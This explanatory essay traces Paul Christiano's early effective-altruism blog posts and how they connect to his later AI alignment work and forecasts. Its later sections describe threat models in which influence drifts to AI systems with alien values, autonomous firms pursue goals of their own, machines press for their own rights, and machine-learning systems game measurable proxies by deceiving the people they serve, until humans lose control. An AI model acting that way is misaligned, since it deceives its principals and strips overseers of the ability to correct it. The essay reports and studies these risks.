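# Paul Christiano's Rational Altruist blog and how his early views compare with his later work on AI alignment

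## What was Rational Altruist, and what did it say about doing good?

Paul Christiano is an American computer scientist who works on AI alignment, which means making an AI system try to do what its operators want. From about 2012 to 2014, as a doctoral student, he wrote the blog Rational Altruist, subtitled "Adventures of a would-be do-gooder". Most of its posts are about how someone who wants to do as much good as possible should use their money and time. A few are about machine intelligence. Christiano has since become one of the best-known researchers in AI safety, and he has published steadily enough that readers can compare his early views with his current ones.

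### The author and his blogs

When Pablo Stafforini interviewed him for *Paul Christiano on cause prioritization* in March 2014, Christiano was a graduate student at UC Berkeley working on algorithms and quantum computing. He had a mathematics degree from MIT and advised two organisations: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to altruists. He finished his doctorate in 2017 and went to OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language model alignment team (Filan, 2021). He left at the start of 2021, mainly because he wanted to return to conceptual and theoretical problems, as he wrote in *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session. He founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), later became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and then went back to lead ARC. In September 2026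 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and explained why in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026).

Christiano introduced Rational Altruist to readers of the forum LessWrong in *Link blog on effective altruism*. Effective altruism is a movement of people who use evidence and argument to look for ways to do the most good per dollar or hour. He said he had started writing about the subject more broadly, "rather than focusing on AI risk". One reader found the style clear but emotionless. Christiano answered that he was writing for people who already expect careful thought to be useful, and that he would not give up much objectivity to be more engaging.

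The posts cover when to give, whether altruists should fund technology or profitable companies, whether it makes sense to spread one's moral values, and how AI might affect the distribution of wealth. Christiano put his more technical ideas about AI on a separate blog, Ordinary Ideas. After Rational Altruist stopped, he again split his writing between two blogs, with his research proposals on AI Alignment and more or less everything else on Sideways View. Sideways View is the closer successor to Rational Altruist, and the *EA reading list: Paul Christiano*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts posts from both in one list of writings on general altruistic topics.

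### Why he cared about the far future

In *The golden rule*, Christiano (2014) wrote that one maxim captures most of his moral intuitions: do unto others as you would have them do unto you. Almost everyone finds that rule appealing, and he wanted to explain how he had started from it and ended up with unusual ethical views. His view about future people did the most to shape the rest of the blog. In an October 2014 essay for the Effective Altruism Forum, he said that he values the welfare of a future person nearly as much as that of a living one. Because future people may vastly outnumber the living, he thought their total welfare matters substantially more. He therefore considered the far future, thousands to millions of years ahead, the most important period morally.

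Christiano was not a strict utilitarian, who would count only total welfare. In the same essay he said that he mostly tried to be nice to people, partly because this often had good effects. Another reason, which he said counted for a lot, was that he had softened the utilitarian perspective and held a view of decision-making designed partly to match ordinary intuitions about what we ought to do. He hoped that effective altruists would find a compromise between concern for the far future and the ordinary intuition that moral behaviour makes everyone's life better.

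Most people who hear this view doubt the practical side of it. Who can predict what a donation will do in a million years? Christiano (2014), in *We can probably influence the far future*, offered an answer that does not require anyone to make that prediction today. Spelled out, it has four steps:

1. At some point, somebody will probably get a chance to affect the far future in a way they can foresee.
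2. Those who have more money, knowledge and skill at that point will be able to do more with the chance.
3. People today can predictably add to those resources, for instance by investing.
4. So people today can predictably affect the far future, although they cannot yet say what the chance will be.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a one in five probability that such a chance comes this century, and that doubling the resources of far-sighted altruists would then raise the probability of a good outcome by one percentage point. Doubling those resources now would raise the overall probability by a fifth of a percentage point, which is small but applies to the whole future. To reject the conclusion, a sceptic has to claim that nobody will ever be in a better position, or that nothing saved today will last until somebody is, and either claim is much stronger than saying that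 we are ignorant now.

The second claim is more promising for the sceptic. Savings can disappear or pass to people with other aims. Other people save too, so what counts may be one's share of the world's resources rather than the amount. Christiano suggested that the arrival of human-level AI might be the moment when shares would matter, and he discussed this in a separate post that year.

The argument has lasted well among people who share his concern. *The Long-Term Future*, an introductory profile on the effective altruism movement's website, credits it to Christiano and adds that studying how to influence the long run is another way to prepare for an opportunity that has not come yet. The argument also gives people something to do before they settle on a cause. In October 2013, 80,000 Hours' *Influencing the Far Future* listed the approaches then popular among people who put the long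 run first, and warned that listing an approach did not mean endorsing it. Someone who doubts every approach on such a list can still build capacity.

### Saving, learning and paying for results

If capacity matters that much, a donor may do better to wait. Christiano had reached this conclusion a year earlier through a more practical argument. He first compared the interest on savings with the returns on good deeds in *Giving now vs. later* (2013), and he explained the comparison to Stafforini with the example of a cash transfer to a poor family. The money earns the family a very high return at first, but as the benefits spread to more people, the return falls towards the growth rate of the world economy, which is lower than the return on investments. The high early return multiplies the gift only once, so it is a reason to give sooner only if that multiplier is shrinking from year to year.

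Three months later, Christiano (2013) argued in *The best reason to give later* that there was a much stronger reason to wait, which was that donors are learning. People had rigorously assessed only a small fraction of charities, and a smaller fraction of everything an altruist might do. Close study had found large gaps between the best and worst options, and he expected similar gaps in areas such as political advocacy. He told Stafforini that his favourite charity in ten years' time might well do several times as much good per dollar as his current favourite. If it did three times as much, and if investments returned 5 percent a year while good deeds compounded at 3 percent (rates chosen only for illustration), waiting ten years would multiply the good done by about 3.6. Learning contributes a factor of 3 to that total, and interest a factor of only 1.2.

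Christiano recognized that if everybody waits to give, nobody learns, because donors learn from what they and others do rather than from the passage of time. So he recommended delaying most direct giving while spending more on the few activities that produce knowledge, such as much of the work of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Handing out malaria nets is good, but it is a poor way to find out what to do next. He hoped to keep some benefits of giving now, such as making the movement credible, by having donors publicly commit money to donor-advised funds, which hold money for charity until the donor picks a recipient. He also looked for projects with returns high enough to justify spending immediately and found two plausible ones: building the movement and working on the impacts of AI. He thought learning was the most valuable output of these projects too.

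Christiano told Stafforini that rapidly growing competition for the best opportunities was a fairly compelling reason to act early, but he thought that people overestimate it. If well-informed donors control 0.1 percent of philanthropy and their share grows by 20 percent a year, they control all of it within 40 years, so such fast growth must be brief and exceptional. He was also hopeful about the rewards of patience. In *Conversation with Paul Christiano on Cause Prioritization Research* (Grace, 2014), he said that in the very long term he would not be surprised if the best interventions were ten or a hundred times better than current guesses. He also admitted that his views on these questions rested largely on a priori reasoning.

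The post "Certificates of impact" (2014) proposed a way for donors to pay for good work after learning whether it was good. Anyone who does something useful can declare that they own a certificate for it and sell that certificate. Buyers are supposed to pay exactly what they would have paid to make the thing happen. Investors could finance a malaria vaccine, receive the certificates if it works, and sell them to a philanthropist who cares about malaria. If everyone who valued a given kind of result used the system, the price of a certificate would settle at the cost of producing one more unit of that result, because any gap would let somebody profit by closing it. Christiano saw a problem with this, because work that was cheap, or that people would have done anyway, would sell at the same price, and the first donors to adopt the scheme would bear most of that loss. In 2015 he tried the idea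 on a small scale with the Impact Purchase, which bought certificates for finished projects.

### Is faster progress good?

Rational Altruist contains two views of technological progress that seem hard to reconcile. In "Contributing to tech progress", Christiano wrote that speeding up technology may be one of the most efficient ways to make the world richer, though he did not yet have much quantitative evidence for this. In "Altruism and profit", he defended the idea against people who think markets already pay for all the research worth doing. But in "How useful is 'Progress'?" (2013), he argued that progress as such is worth surprisingly little to someone who cares about the far future.

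His readers on LessWrong were puzzled, and one complained that the argument assumed its conclusion. In the comments on *Link blog on effective altruism*, Christiano admitted that he consistently had trouble explaining it. He described any action as the sum of two changes, one that pushes the world further along its existing path and one that pushes it off that path. He argued that the second typically matters much more to anyone who cares equally about all times. He added that this conflicted with his intuition that economic growth and basic science are good, and that if the analysis held, he would have to reconsider how useful his own research was.

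Christiano argues for the same view at length in the October 2014 essay. The usual case for progress is that it has gone along with better lives for centuries, so more of it should be good. Christiano accepts the history but thinks two facts fully explain it. Better technology makes people better off at the time, and it helps them develop the next technology. He thinks these facts don't imply that faster progress improves the far future, because growth must end. He uses an illustration from the economist Robin Hanson: if the economy grew at a hundredth of its present rate for a hundredth of the sun's remaining life, each atom in the galaxy would have to be worth more than all of modern society, by a factor of over 140 digits. He expects progress to slow to almost nothing long before that, leaving our distant descendants on the same plateau whether we hurry or not. If someone had magically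 replaced the world of 1800 with that of 1900, the nineteenth century would have been much nicer to live in, but the same events would have followed afterwards, a hundred years sooner.

Christiano says the usual case for progress is right for the next 100 years, and perhaps the next 500, and that progress is a dominant consideration over that period. The two sets of posts are consistent because making society richer and making the very long run better are separate goals. He calls the disagreement painful because he thinks society underrates the gains from growth and he dislikes being on the side that argues against it.

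On this view, the far future depends on the balance between solving problems and creating them. Nearly everything that could permanently ruin human prospects comes from human activity, so general progress brings the dangers forward almost as fast as the defences. The alternative is differential progress, which means advancing the knowledge that solves problems faster than the knowledge that creates them. According to the research group Convergence Analysis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea in 2002 as "differential technological development", and others later widened it beyond technology. Christiano rated differential intellectual progress about ten times as important as intellectual progress across the board, though he gave no calculation for the figure. For example, he thought faster AI development would greatly benefit the present generation, but that understanding where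 AI is heading was probably more important. In a comment he guessed that the social sciences on average improve the balance and the hard sciences worsen it.

One commenter objected that the speed of progress does matter, because the timing of asteroids, supervolcanoes and visits from aliens doesn't depend on our progress, and a more advanced civilisation will cope with them better. Christiano estimated the combined risk at less than 0.01 percent a year. The commenter answered, correctly, that even this adds up to about 10 percent over a thousand years, but the value of faster progress doesn't depend on that total. Bringing all progress forward by one year removes one year of exposure, so it saves at most 0.01 percent of the future's value, however long the exposure would have lasted. Lowering the risk from our own technology by a hundredth of a percentage point does as much good.

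The same commenter had a better objection, which was that we know how to make progress go faster, but nobody has shown how to steer it reliably or how to know whether a given effort moves it the right way. Another commenter pointed out that where donors can make unusually large changes, as they perhaps can with poverty, the size of those changes might outweigh a tenfold difference in importance. Christiano's essay partly answers the objection about steering. He expects work on understanding AI's direction to affect the world much less than work on building AI, and says that people who count this against differential progress ask too much of it. That is a reasonable defence of small effects, but it does not help if we cannot tell which direction an effect has, and the argument from plateaus does not address that problem.

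Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), by the philosopher Toby Ord, starts from almost the same question: what happens if all kinds of progress come a year early? If civilisation one day fills billions of billions of worlds, Ord argues, an extra year in that condition is worth a great deal. Preventing extinction can be worth still more, because its value also grows with the length of the future. So Ord accepts Christiano's ranking, in which a plateau makes advancing progress less valuable than reducing extinction risk, but denies that the plateau makes progress nearly worthless, as Christiano's readers may suppose it does. Showing that progress might be neutral or harmful would require asking when civilisation ends and whether faster progress brings that date closer.

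### From the 2014 argument to the 2026 pause

Christiano soon faced a version of this question about his own work. At OpenAI he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. RLHF makes models behave more as people want, but it also makes them more useful, which may attract investment in AI and lead to dangerous systems sooner. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) weighed the two effects and stood by his decision to work on RLHF.

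He said work on RLHF was useful because researchers need simple solutions in place before they can study how those fail, and because more ambitious methods, including his own iterated amplification, use the same ingredients. As for the downside, his "wild guess" was that between 2017 and 2020 he sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He doubted that holding RLHF back would have gained much time, because he thought people would have underestimated AI for longer and then caught up more abruptly. He also expected most effective safety work to happen once researchers had systems close to being dangerous.

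One commenter thought this far too lenient. He argued that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, worth roughly $10 billion in extra AI investment, and that RLHF was the main difference between ChatGPT and its predecessor. Christiano replied that the chat format and easy access mattered more, and that the public would have noticed how good the models were within months anyway. They disagree about how much a single release can change history, and measuring RLHF alone won't settle that.

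The 2023 post has the same structure as the 2014 argument. Christiano divides his work into a part that speeds up AI and a part that changes how AI turns out, finds the first part small, and judges the work by the second. The 2023 post does not mention the earlier argument, so this continuity is an inference from the two texts. But in 2014 he considered speeding up everything, which he found close to neutral for the far future. Speeding up AI without speeding up alignment changes the balance for the worse, so the 2014 framework would also count it as a harm. His case depends on that harm being as small as he says.

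In a September 2026 statement, Christiano listed "slowing development as necessary" among the things AI developers can do on their own. He was more direct in a November interview with Dwarkesh Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, where he argued that laboratories should pause algorithmic progress until they can secure their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and their research secrets. In the same interview, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, explains why security comes first. If a rival can steal the models and methods, a company that discovers its systems are out of control will find it very hard to slow down, because somebody else will carry on with the same technology. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, states a more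 demanding condition, under which the pause lasts until both alignment and security are ready, which could take far longer.

Halting one kind of research while security and alignment catch up sounds different from Christiano's 2014 essay, but it is still a form of differential progress. In 2014 he wrote that he was uncomfortable with plans that slow growth, because the burden falls on people alive today and their children, and in 2023 he called it unwise to delay AI by declining to make it more useful. However, he never held that all progress should go at full speed. The pause holds back one kind of research, whereas in 2014 he had mostly talked about speeding up other kinds. It is also consistent with what he said about RLHF. He had argued that slowing down early gains little, because the useful safety work comes when dangerous systems are close, and by November 2026 he thought they were.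 The texts seem to best fit the reading that he kept the principle and changed his mind about how near the danger is, though this is again an inference.

The 2014 argument implies that a delay affecting everything equally would do almost nothing for the far future, so the pause is worthwhile only if protective work continues while dangerous work stops. Security work could continue, since a company can guard its models better without inventing new training methods. It is less clear that alignment work could. According to Patel, Christiano thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control, and the hope is that AI systems will find the answer themselves as their abilities grow rapidly. To that extent, a pause would also delay the AI systems that are supposed to find the solution.

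## Why did he expect the future to be good, and did he keep that view?

Anyone who thinks the far future matters most needs a view on how it will go by default. If it will probably go well, the main task is to avoid disasters along the way, and if not, someone has to change its direction. Christiano (2013) gave a hopeful answer in *Why might the future be good?*, and he tested the assumptions behind it in much of his later writing.

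### The argument of February 2013

Christiano compared two ways the future might turn out well. In one, people mostly look after themselves, bargain with each other, and end up with a world that is pleasant to live in. In the other, altruists deliberately use their influence to make the world good. He put most of his hope in the second. Many people expect competition to eliminate altruists, so he first had to argue that it does not.

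Christiano reasoned that almost any long-term goal requires the same behaviour at the start. Someone who wants a universe full of happy people and someone who wants a universe full of copies of himself both need to survive, gather resources and defend them. Selection therefore does little to favour one over the other, but it does favour patience. Patient investors end up richer. People who care about the future may have more children to influence it, and people who care what government looks like in a century will work on that instead of on winning this year. He expected that, if selection works efficiently, the most influential values in a thousand years will be those of people who care today about what happens then.

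He offered two explanations for why history doesn't look like this. Animals do not plan backwards from distant goals, so evolution could only give them short-sighted drives that happen to make them multiply. Humans also pass on their values badly. Children form their own values, and a charitable foundation drifts towards the values of whatever staff it can hire. He thought machine intelligence might change this more than anything else, because its makers could choose its values directly.

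Christiano then considered what patient people want. He admitted that he was not well equipped to answer this, and that his impressions came mostly from academics and intellectuals. He noticed that people who think about the distant future tend to reach socially admirable judgments, and that most dislike fixing values in haste. In his impression, even those who care especially about their own nation or family rarely want to spend much of civilisation's wealth on them. He concluded that a successful bargain among humanity's long-term interests would be worse than his own values by "perhaps a factor of 10, probably not a factor of 1000", as judged by his own values.

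Finally, he argued that altruists produce far more value than other people do with the same resources. Selfish people have no particular reason to create large populations or to ensure that later generations can enjoy their lives, and a selfish economy might fill with machines that feel nothing. He suspected that altruistic preferences would account for most of the value in the world even if altruists controlled only 1 percent of the resources. So he was less concerned with making people more altruistic than with getting to the future without disruption.

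Christiano argues the selection step most carefully, while the step about values has the least evidence behind it. The argument also depends on today's long-term values surviving until selection has taken effect. A LessWrong reader pointed this out under *Why might the future be good?*, and Christiano agreed that values could change in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence, a possibility he had not addressed. He thought the probability that people would handle this well was above 50 percent, but not as high as 90 percent.

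### Why not spread better values?

In *Against moral advocacy*, published that June, Christiano (2013) rejected the project of changing people's values, even though it looks like an obvious one if the bargain yields only a tenth of the value he would choose. He thought it far-fetched that anyone could shift the values of the far future, but his main objection was that success would not be particularly desirable.

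*Considerations for growing the pie*, a later essay on the same choice, quotes his reasons at length. Groups with different values can work to make the pie bigger or to take a bigger slice, and all of them would prefer that everyone make it bigger. For example, two groups might share a pie of 100 equally, and each can either add 10 to the pie or take 8 from the other. A group that adds 10 gains only 5 itself, so taking looks better whatever the other group does. But each group ends up with 60 if both add, compared with 50 if both take.

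This is a prisoner's dilemma, where two players who each follow their own interest both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Christiano asked what you should do if the other player is a perfect copy of you, created a few seconds ago. The copy will presumably choose as you do, so cooperating seems right. He then asked how long the copy must have lived its own life before you should betray it. Questions like this led him to say that he would often cooperate with no realistic hope of getting anything in return, and he thought the reasoning might apply even more strongly to groups. He also had a practical reason to cooperate, since altruists achieve much of what they do because the rest of the world is basically on their side. And he wanted to give some weight to the preferences of people who would still disagree with him after reflection.

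The post answered an essay by Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering. Tomasik had argued that people with unusual values can often do more by spreading them than by preventing extinction, because enlarging a small group of supporters by a few percent is much easier than lowering the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percent. He resisted Christiano's reply at first, but later added a note to his essay saying that he had come to find the strategic case for compromise more persuasive than he had realised. He made an exception for arguments and thought experiments that help people discover what they already care about, because nobody loses from those.

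The argument is weakest when someone does not reciprocate. One reader of *Considerations for growing the pie* objected that the biggest winners in real life persuade everyone else to grow the pie while they prepare to take it. Even when people do compromise, bargains necessarily give more to whoever has more power, according to *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, an essay published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing future suffering. So even someone who accepts Christiano's case against moral advocacy has to ask who will hold power when people strike the bargain.

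### Who will own the future?

Christiano (2014) addressed that question with a deliberately naive model in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*. In the model, today's resources produce tomorrow's, and whoever controls today's normally controls what they produce. He divided control among values rather than people, since one person's wealth may serve their self-interest, their family and their ideals in different proportions. Some values favour investing everything and others favour spending. The share held by values that favour spending shrinks until extremely patient values hold nearly all the wealth, and the shares then stay constant. Under this model, somebody who receives 1 percent of the world's resources today could still have 1 percent a very long time from now.

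Nothing like this has happened. Christiano thought this was mostly because people are the most important resource in the world and nobody can control the next generation of them. He gave four examples and argued that machine intelligence could reverse each one.

| Why 1 percent of the world's wealth does not stay 1 percent | What machine intelligence may change |
|---|---|
| The next generation forms its own values | Owners can probably, in time, choose the values of new machines |
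| Most income goes to wages, so 1 percent of capital earns only about 0.3 percent of world output | Machines do the work, so the owner of 1 percent of them also collects 1 percent of the income from labour |
| Governments tax large fortunes and redistribute them | Machines may win political representation, and would then have no reason to vote their own values out of influence |
| Owners die, and their successors want slightly different things | A machine with exactly the owner's values can manage the fortune indefinitely |

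He also considered the case where an owner has bad luck and keeps losing part of what they produce to strangers who happen to be in the right place. In that case, being in the right place is itself a kind of capital, and an investor with 1 percent of everything can own 1 percent of that too.

An invented example shows why the obstacles matter so much. Suppose a patient group owns 1 percent of the world's wealth, and its wealth grows by 5 percent a year while everyone else's grows by 3 percent. The ratio of the group's wealth to everyone else's starts at 1 to 99 and rises by a factor of 1.05/1.03 each year, so the group owns half of all wealth after ln 99 / ln(1.05/1.03) years, or about 239. That is about eight generations of heirs, any of whom may change the plan. If machines speed up the economy so that the rates become 50 and 30 percent, the group reaches half in about 32 years, which is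 within one working life.

Christiano called the result a "crystallization of influence", the point at which the shares of resources serving different values stop changing. He thought it plausible but very far from certain. The patient values in the model need not be human, however. A machine pursuing a distant goal will save and expand just as a far-sighted philanthropist would. Christiano worried that influence might shift considerably during the transition, perhaps largely to machines with alien values, and then stop shifting. The future would lose most of its potential without any single catastrophe, the kind of ending that Bostrom calls a "whimper".

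In 2013, Christiano saw the accurate copying of values as a reason for hope, because it would let patient and mostly decent people shape what came next. In the 2014 post, accurate copying would also make a mistake permanent. He did not describe this as a change of mind, and his concession in the 2013 comments already pointed towards it. The two texts suggest that he still expected values to be copied accurately but no longer took for granted that they would be human values.

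### The problem of patient fanatics

The example above has only two groups. *Should we expect the future to be good?*, a paper from a 2024 fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk, adds a third group, fanatics who care a great deal about the future and want something terrible. It uses the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, dx/dt = x(f − f̄), where x is a group's share of the population, f is its growth rate and f̄ is the average rate. A group gains share whenever it grows faster than average.

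In the paper's main case, people who roughly share Christiano's values start at 1 percent of the population with a growth rate of 1.5. Fanatics start at 0.2 percent with a rate of 1.8, and the short-sighted majority has a rate of 1. Solving the equation shows that the fanatics catch up with the aligned group between the fifth and sixth steps, when each has about 11 percent. The aligned group easily outgrows the majority but loses to the fanatics. Its share peaks at just over 20 percent a few steps later, and by the fifteenth step it is down to about 5 percent and still falling.

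The author concedes that no fanatical group is likely to keep such an advantage forever, but thinks the same is true of the aligned group. Fanatical movements have spread fast in times of fear and crisis, and their members are more willing to seize power and silence opponents. The author also disputes that patient people will have the most influence. Those who care about the long run and know how little they understand may hesitate to act drastically, while a politician with no interest in the next century can still change it. Altruists who did gain control might fail to build machines that share their values, or might succeed and later regret the values they chose.

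Several points favor Christiano here. He claimed only that the mixture of long-term values would be tolerable, not that altruists would outgrow every other patient group. His 2014 model also limits the advantage of patience, because nobody can invest more than everything they have. Once two groups both do that, neither gains on the other, so the fanatics' extra 0.3 must come from something else, such as recruitment or conquest. Other groups can anticipate this and combine against it, and he had said in 2013 that people with different values would coordinate to stop a rival from expanding unchecked.

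That reply works better for slow competition over a thousand years than for a sudden transition. If shares stop changing soon after human-level AI arrives, a temporary lead at that moment may become permanent, and those who hesitate have little chance to catch up. The paper mostly sets aside permanent lock-in of values, which makes its objection stronger. Christiano's impressions of what academics want for the distant future are also weak evidence of what the most powerful people will want during such a transition. The critique only slightly weakens his claim about patience, but it casts more doubt on his claim that patient values will be decent.

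### What the later posts keep

Christiano returned to alien values in "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?" (2018). Under his narrow definition of alignment, a machine that ignores its operators but has admirable aims of its own is unaligned, though people might still be glad it existed. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* quotes him as saying that many people feel strongly that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. Christiano did not share that confidence. In 2014 he had written that it was tempting to be cosmopolitan about machines owning much of the future, but that machines would not automatically share this attitude, any more than bacteria or corporations do, and he restated that warning in 2018.

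He gave up the simple contrast between human values and alien ones. He now asked which unaligned systems would make good successors, and considered, for example, one that came out of a simulated civilisation somewhat like ours. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* goes further and suggests that pessimism about unaligned AI often comes from the stereotype of a machine that turns everything into paperclips. If so, a crystallization of influence in favour of machines might be less bad than the 2014 post implies. But a system's values could be less strange than a drive to make paperclips and still be worth little, so somebody would have to examine the particular system.

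A year later, Christiano (2019) returned to the competition for resources in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The name comes from games in which an extra move can never hurt. In such a game the second player cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy. Christiano's assumption is that whatever plan an unaligned AI might use to shape the long run, people with aligned AI can use a matching plan to gain flexible influence, meaning resources they can later spend on whatever they decide they want. If so, people who start with nearly all the world's resources should be able to keep nearly all of them.

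Two ideas from the blog seem to survive here, that most goals call for the same strategy at first and that shares then tend to persist, though this continuity is an inference. In 2013 he had called the dynamic one of the most solid features of an uncertain future, but by 2019 he was looking for ways it could fail. A commenter pointed out that an unaligned AI has a definite goal to plan for, while an aligned AI serves people who have not made up their minds, so it cannot simply copy the plan. Christiano answered that the assumption was about exactly this question of whether plans translate.

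He had described a related difficulty in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. An AI might propose a design for a particle accelerator and support it with physics that nobody can follow. People could then approve the design without understanding it, or refuse and permanently give up a large range of things their AI could do. An unaligned AI that needs nobody's approval does not face this choice, so people who insist on understanding may fall behind.

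The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a deeper doubt about the same assumption. He argues that even if alignment is solved, agents with good values may lose to agents with "locust-like" values, who seek growth and power for their own sake. Christiano argued in 2013 that a good planner can imitate a locust for as long as necessary and do good afterwards. That argument fails if the planner can never safely stop imitating the locust, or if the imitation requires destroying what the planner wanted to protect.

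By 2021 Christiano had proposed a way to keep the two activities apart. In *decoupling deliberation from competition*, he described alignment as one step towards a world where people can work out what they want without also having to fight for their position. Aligned AI systems would earn money, provide security and if necessary wage wars for their owners. Meanwhile the owners would talk, learn and change at a comfortable pace, and later tell the AI systems how to use what the systems had gained. He counted advertising meant to persuade people as competition, which fits his earlier case against moral advocacy. But he admitted that persuasion is also part of honest discussion, and that he had no clean way to separate the two kinds.

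In the 2021 post, Christiano still trusted reflection but had lost much of his earlier calm about competition. He now feared it could derail human deliberation and push people towards whatever ideas spread best. He did not want to abolish competition, because it also weeds out communities that reason badly. He did not say in the post that he had revised his 2013 view, so this too is an inference, but the shift in emphasis is considerable.

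He was still fairly optimistic. The writer Wei Dai, whose comments had shaped part of the post, expected people to lose well over half of the future's potential value by deliberating badly. Christiano guessed that they would lose 10 percent through mistakes that the wisest living people could avoid, and another 10 percent through harder ones. These figures aren't directly comparable with the factor of ten from 2013, which measured how far other people's values fell short of his own. He thought the avoidable losses would come mainly from people becoming able to lock in a mistaken view before thinking it through, and he called this one of his largest concerns about AI after alignment. He did not think totalitarian states were most of the problem, since a global democracy could make the same mistake. He was inclined to restrict some of the binding commitments that AI would make possible.

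## What did he predict about machine intelligence, and how have his forecasts changed?

In the August post *Three impacts of machine intelligence*, Christiano (2014) expected human-level AI to speed up growth, push human wages very low, and let values other than human ones shape the future. He considered these effects far more important than anything else AI might do, and he wanted people to be able to discuss each one separately. He took many of the ideas from Robin Hanson and the researcher Carl Shulman. He gave human-level AI more than a one in five chance of arriving in his lifetime.

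### Growth, wages and values

Christiano used "faster growth" to mean growth at least ten times as fast as today's, especially in intellectual progress. The usual argument for it relies on a feedback loop. If each year of human research halves the cost of getting machines to do some task, machines can eventually do the research themselves. The next halving then takes six months, the one after that takes three, and progress becomes infinitely fast within a year. Christiano thought that reality would be messier and that returns to research would eventually diminish, but only at a level far beyond human ability. He also pointed out that an economy of machines can grow as fast as robots can build more robots, even without new inventions.

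He supported this with history. About 10,000 years ago, the economy took more than 1,500 years to double. By the seventeenth century it took about 150 years, and in the twentieth about 15. In his data, the growth rate doubled each time the economy doubled about one and a half times, which would take 40 years at the 2014 pace. Each later doubling of the growth rate would take half as long as the one before, so the total time would be 40 + 20 + 10 + …, or 80 years, and growth would become infinite in the 2090s. Christiano put little trust in such extrapolations, and growth had lagged behind the trend for at least 50 years. He concluded only that much faster growth should not surprise anyone.

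One reader objected that investors clearly did not expect this, since they were accepting low interest rates on 30-year government debt. Another replied that traders get almost no feedback on such long forecasts, so these prices mostly reflect common opinion. That reply seems right, but the prediction still depends on the feedback loop and on a trend that had stalled.

Christiano was most certain of his prediction that wages would fall, because he expected machines to eventually do everything people can do, and do it as well. He argued that automation had not lowered wages before because it raised the value of human work, just as carriages once made horses more useful. He expected wages to fall for many kinds of workers but rise for those whose skills still complemented the machines, a group that would shrink to nothing. People would then live mainly on what their machines earned. He stressed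 that he was describing the eventual outcome of automation, not the near future.

He was least sure about values. Christiano found it reassuring that human wishes are almost the only force pushing the world towards a goal, since asteroids and drifting continents change it without aiming at anything. This meant that if humanity survived, it would mostly get the future it wanted. He used PepsiCo to explain what might change. It would be surprising today if PepsiCo came to control 30 percent of the world's resources and spent them on a mission that interested no human being, because people run the company on behalf of other people. An autonomous PepsiCo might pursue profit for its own sake, although profit is useful to society only as a means and worthless as a final goal. Christiano doubted that people could closely manage an economy full of such firms. He also thought most people would not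 care enough to stop them, and that machines would argue persuasively for rights of their own.

He thought governments were unlikely to prevent faster growth or falling wages, and he did not want them to, because he expected both to make people better off. He thought the spread of alien values would probably be harmful but much easier to prevent, so coordination among regulators or researchers was most likely to succeed there. He also felt most strongly about this effect, writing that he would be sad if our descendants pursued uninteresting goals that we had given them because those goals were easy to specify.

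### How abrupt would the change be?

Christiano did not expect any of these changes to come in discrete jumps. Growth had been accelerating for a long time, and wages would start to fall long before everyone was unemployable. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and people call it slow or fast depending on how abrupt it is. In "Takeoff speeds" (2018), on Sideways View, Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. The four years have to end first because otherwise any economy that doubled in one year would automatically count as slow takeoff.

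Doubling in four years means growing by about 19 percent a year, so even a slow takeoff would be unprecedented. In 2014, when output was doubling about every 25 years, he predicted growth at ten times that rate. Output would then double every two and a half years, which falls between the two speeds in the test. Judging from the two posts, he seems to have kept the same view and made it more precise.

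His main argument was that a worse version of something is easier to build, and that a somewhat worse version of human-level AI would have almost as big an impact, so weaker systems should transform the economy first. He expected AI that could produce 50 percent annual growth to arrive years, not months or decades, before AI that could produce 100 percent. He thought this kind of reasoning had a great record with past technologies, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

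Christiano thought the best argument against his view came from human evolution. Chimpanzees have brains fairly similar to ours but almost no technology, so AI might also be of little use until it crosses some threshold. He answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas engineers will make every weaker system as useful as they can. Another critic on LessWrong objected to measuring takeoff by economic output, because people may lose the chance to change course before output speeds up.

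Christiano was never certain that takeoff would be slow. In 2021 he debated takeoff speed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI who expected a much more sudden takeoff. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of the debate, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

In 2023 he told Patel that he expected things to be "pretty abrupt". He still thought that a well-trained chimpanzee would be worth a lot to an employer, so AI would not suddenly become valuable at the human level. But he suspected that the gap between one AI model and the next might be larger than the gap between a chimpanzee and a human. On this view, AI can improve smoothly and still go from modestly useful to better than people within a model generation or two. He did not present this as a change of mind, and it is compatible with the 2018 argument, but it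 leaves much less time for weaker systems to transform the world first.

### Losing control slowly or suddenly

In May 2014, Christiano described a "whimper" in which influence gradually drifts to machines with alien values. This drift could quietly lead to loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. He explained how this might happen in *What failure looks like* (2019).

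Machine learning is good at reaching goals that people can measure over short periods, because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep the ones that work. It can find out how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob work out whether voting for Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants. As AI takes over more work, this difference affects every institution. Police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them, and investors grow rich on paper while their advisers trick them into thinking that they are influencing the world. People correct the worst problems until that job also becomes too complicated for them and machines take it over. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, and a country that slows its adoption of AI falls behind its rivals.

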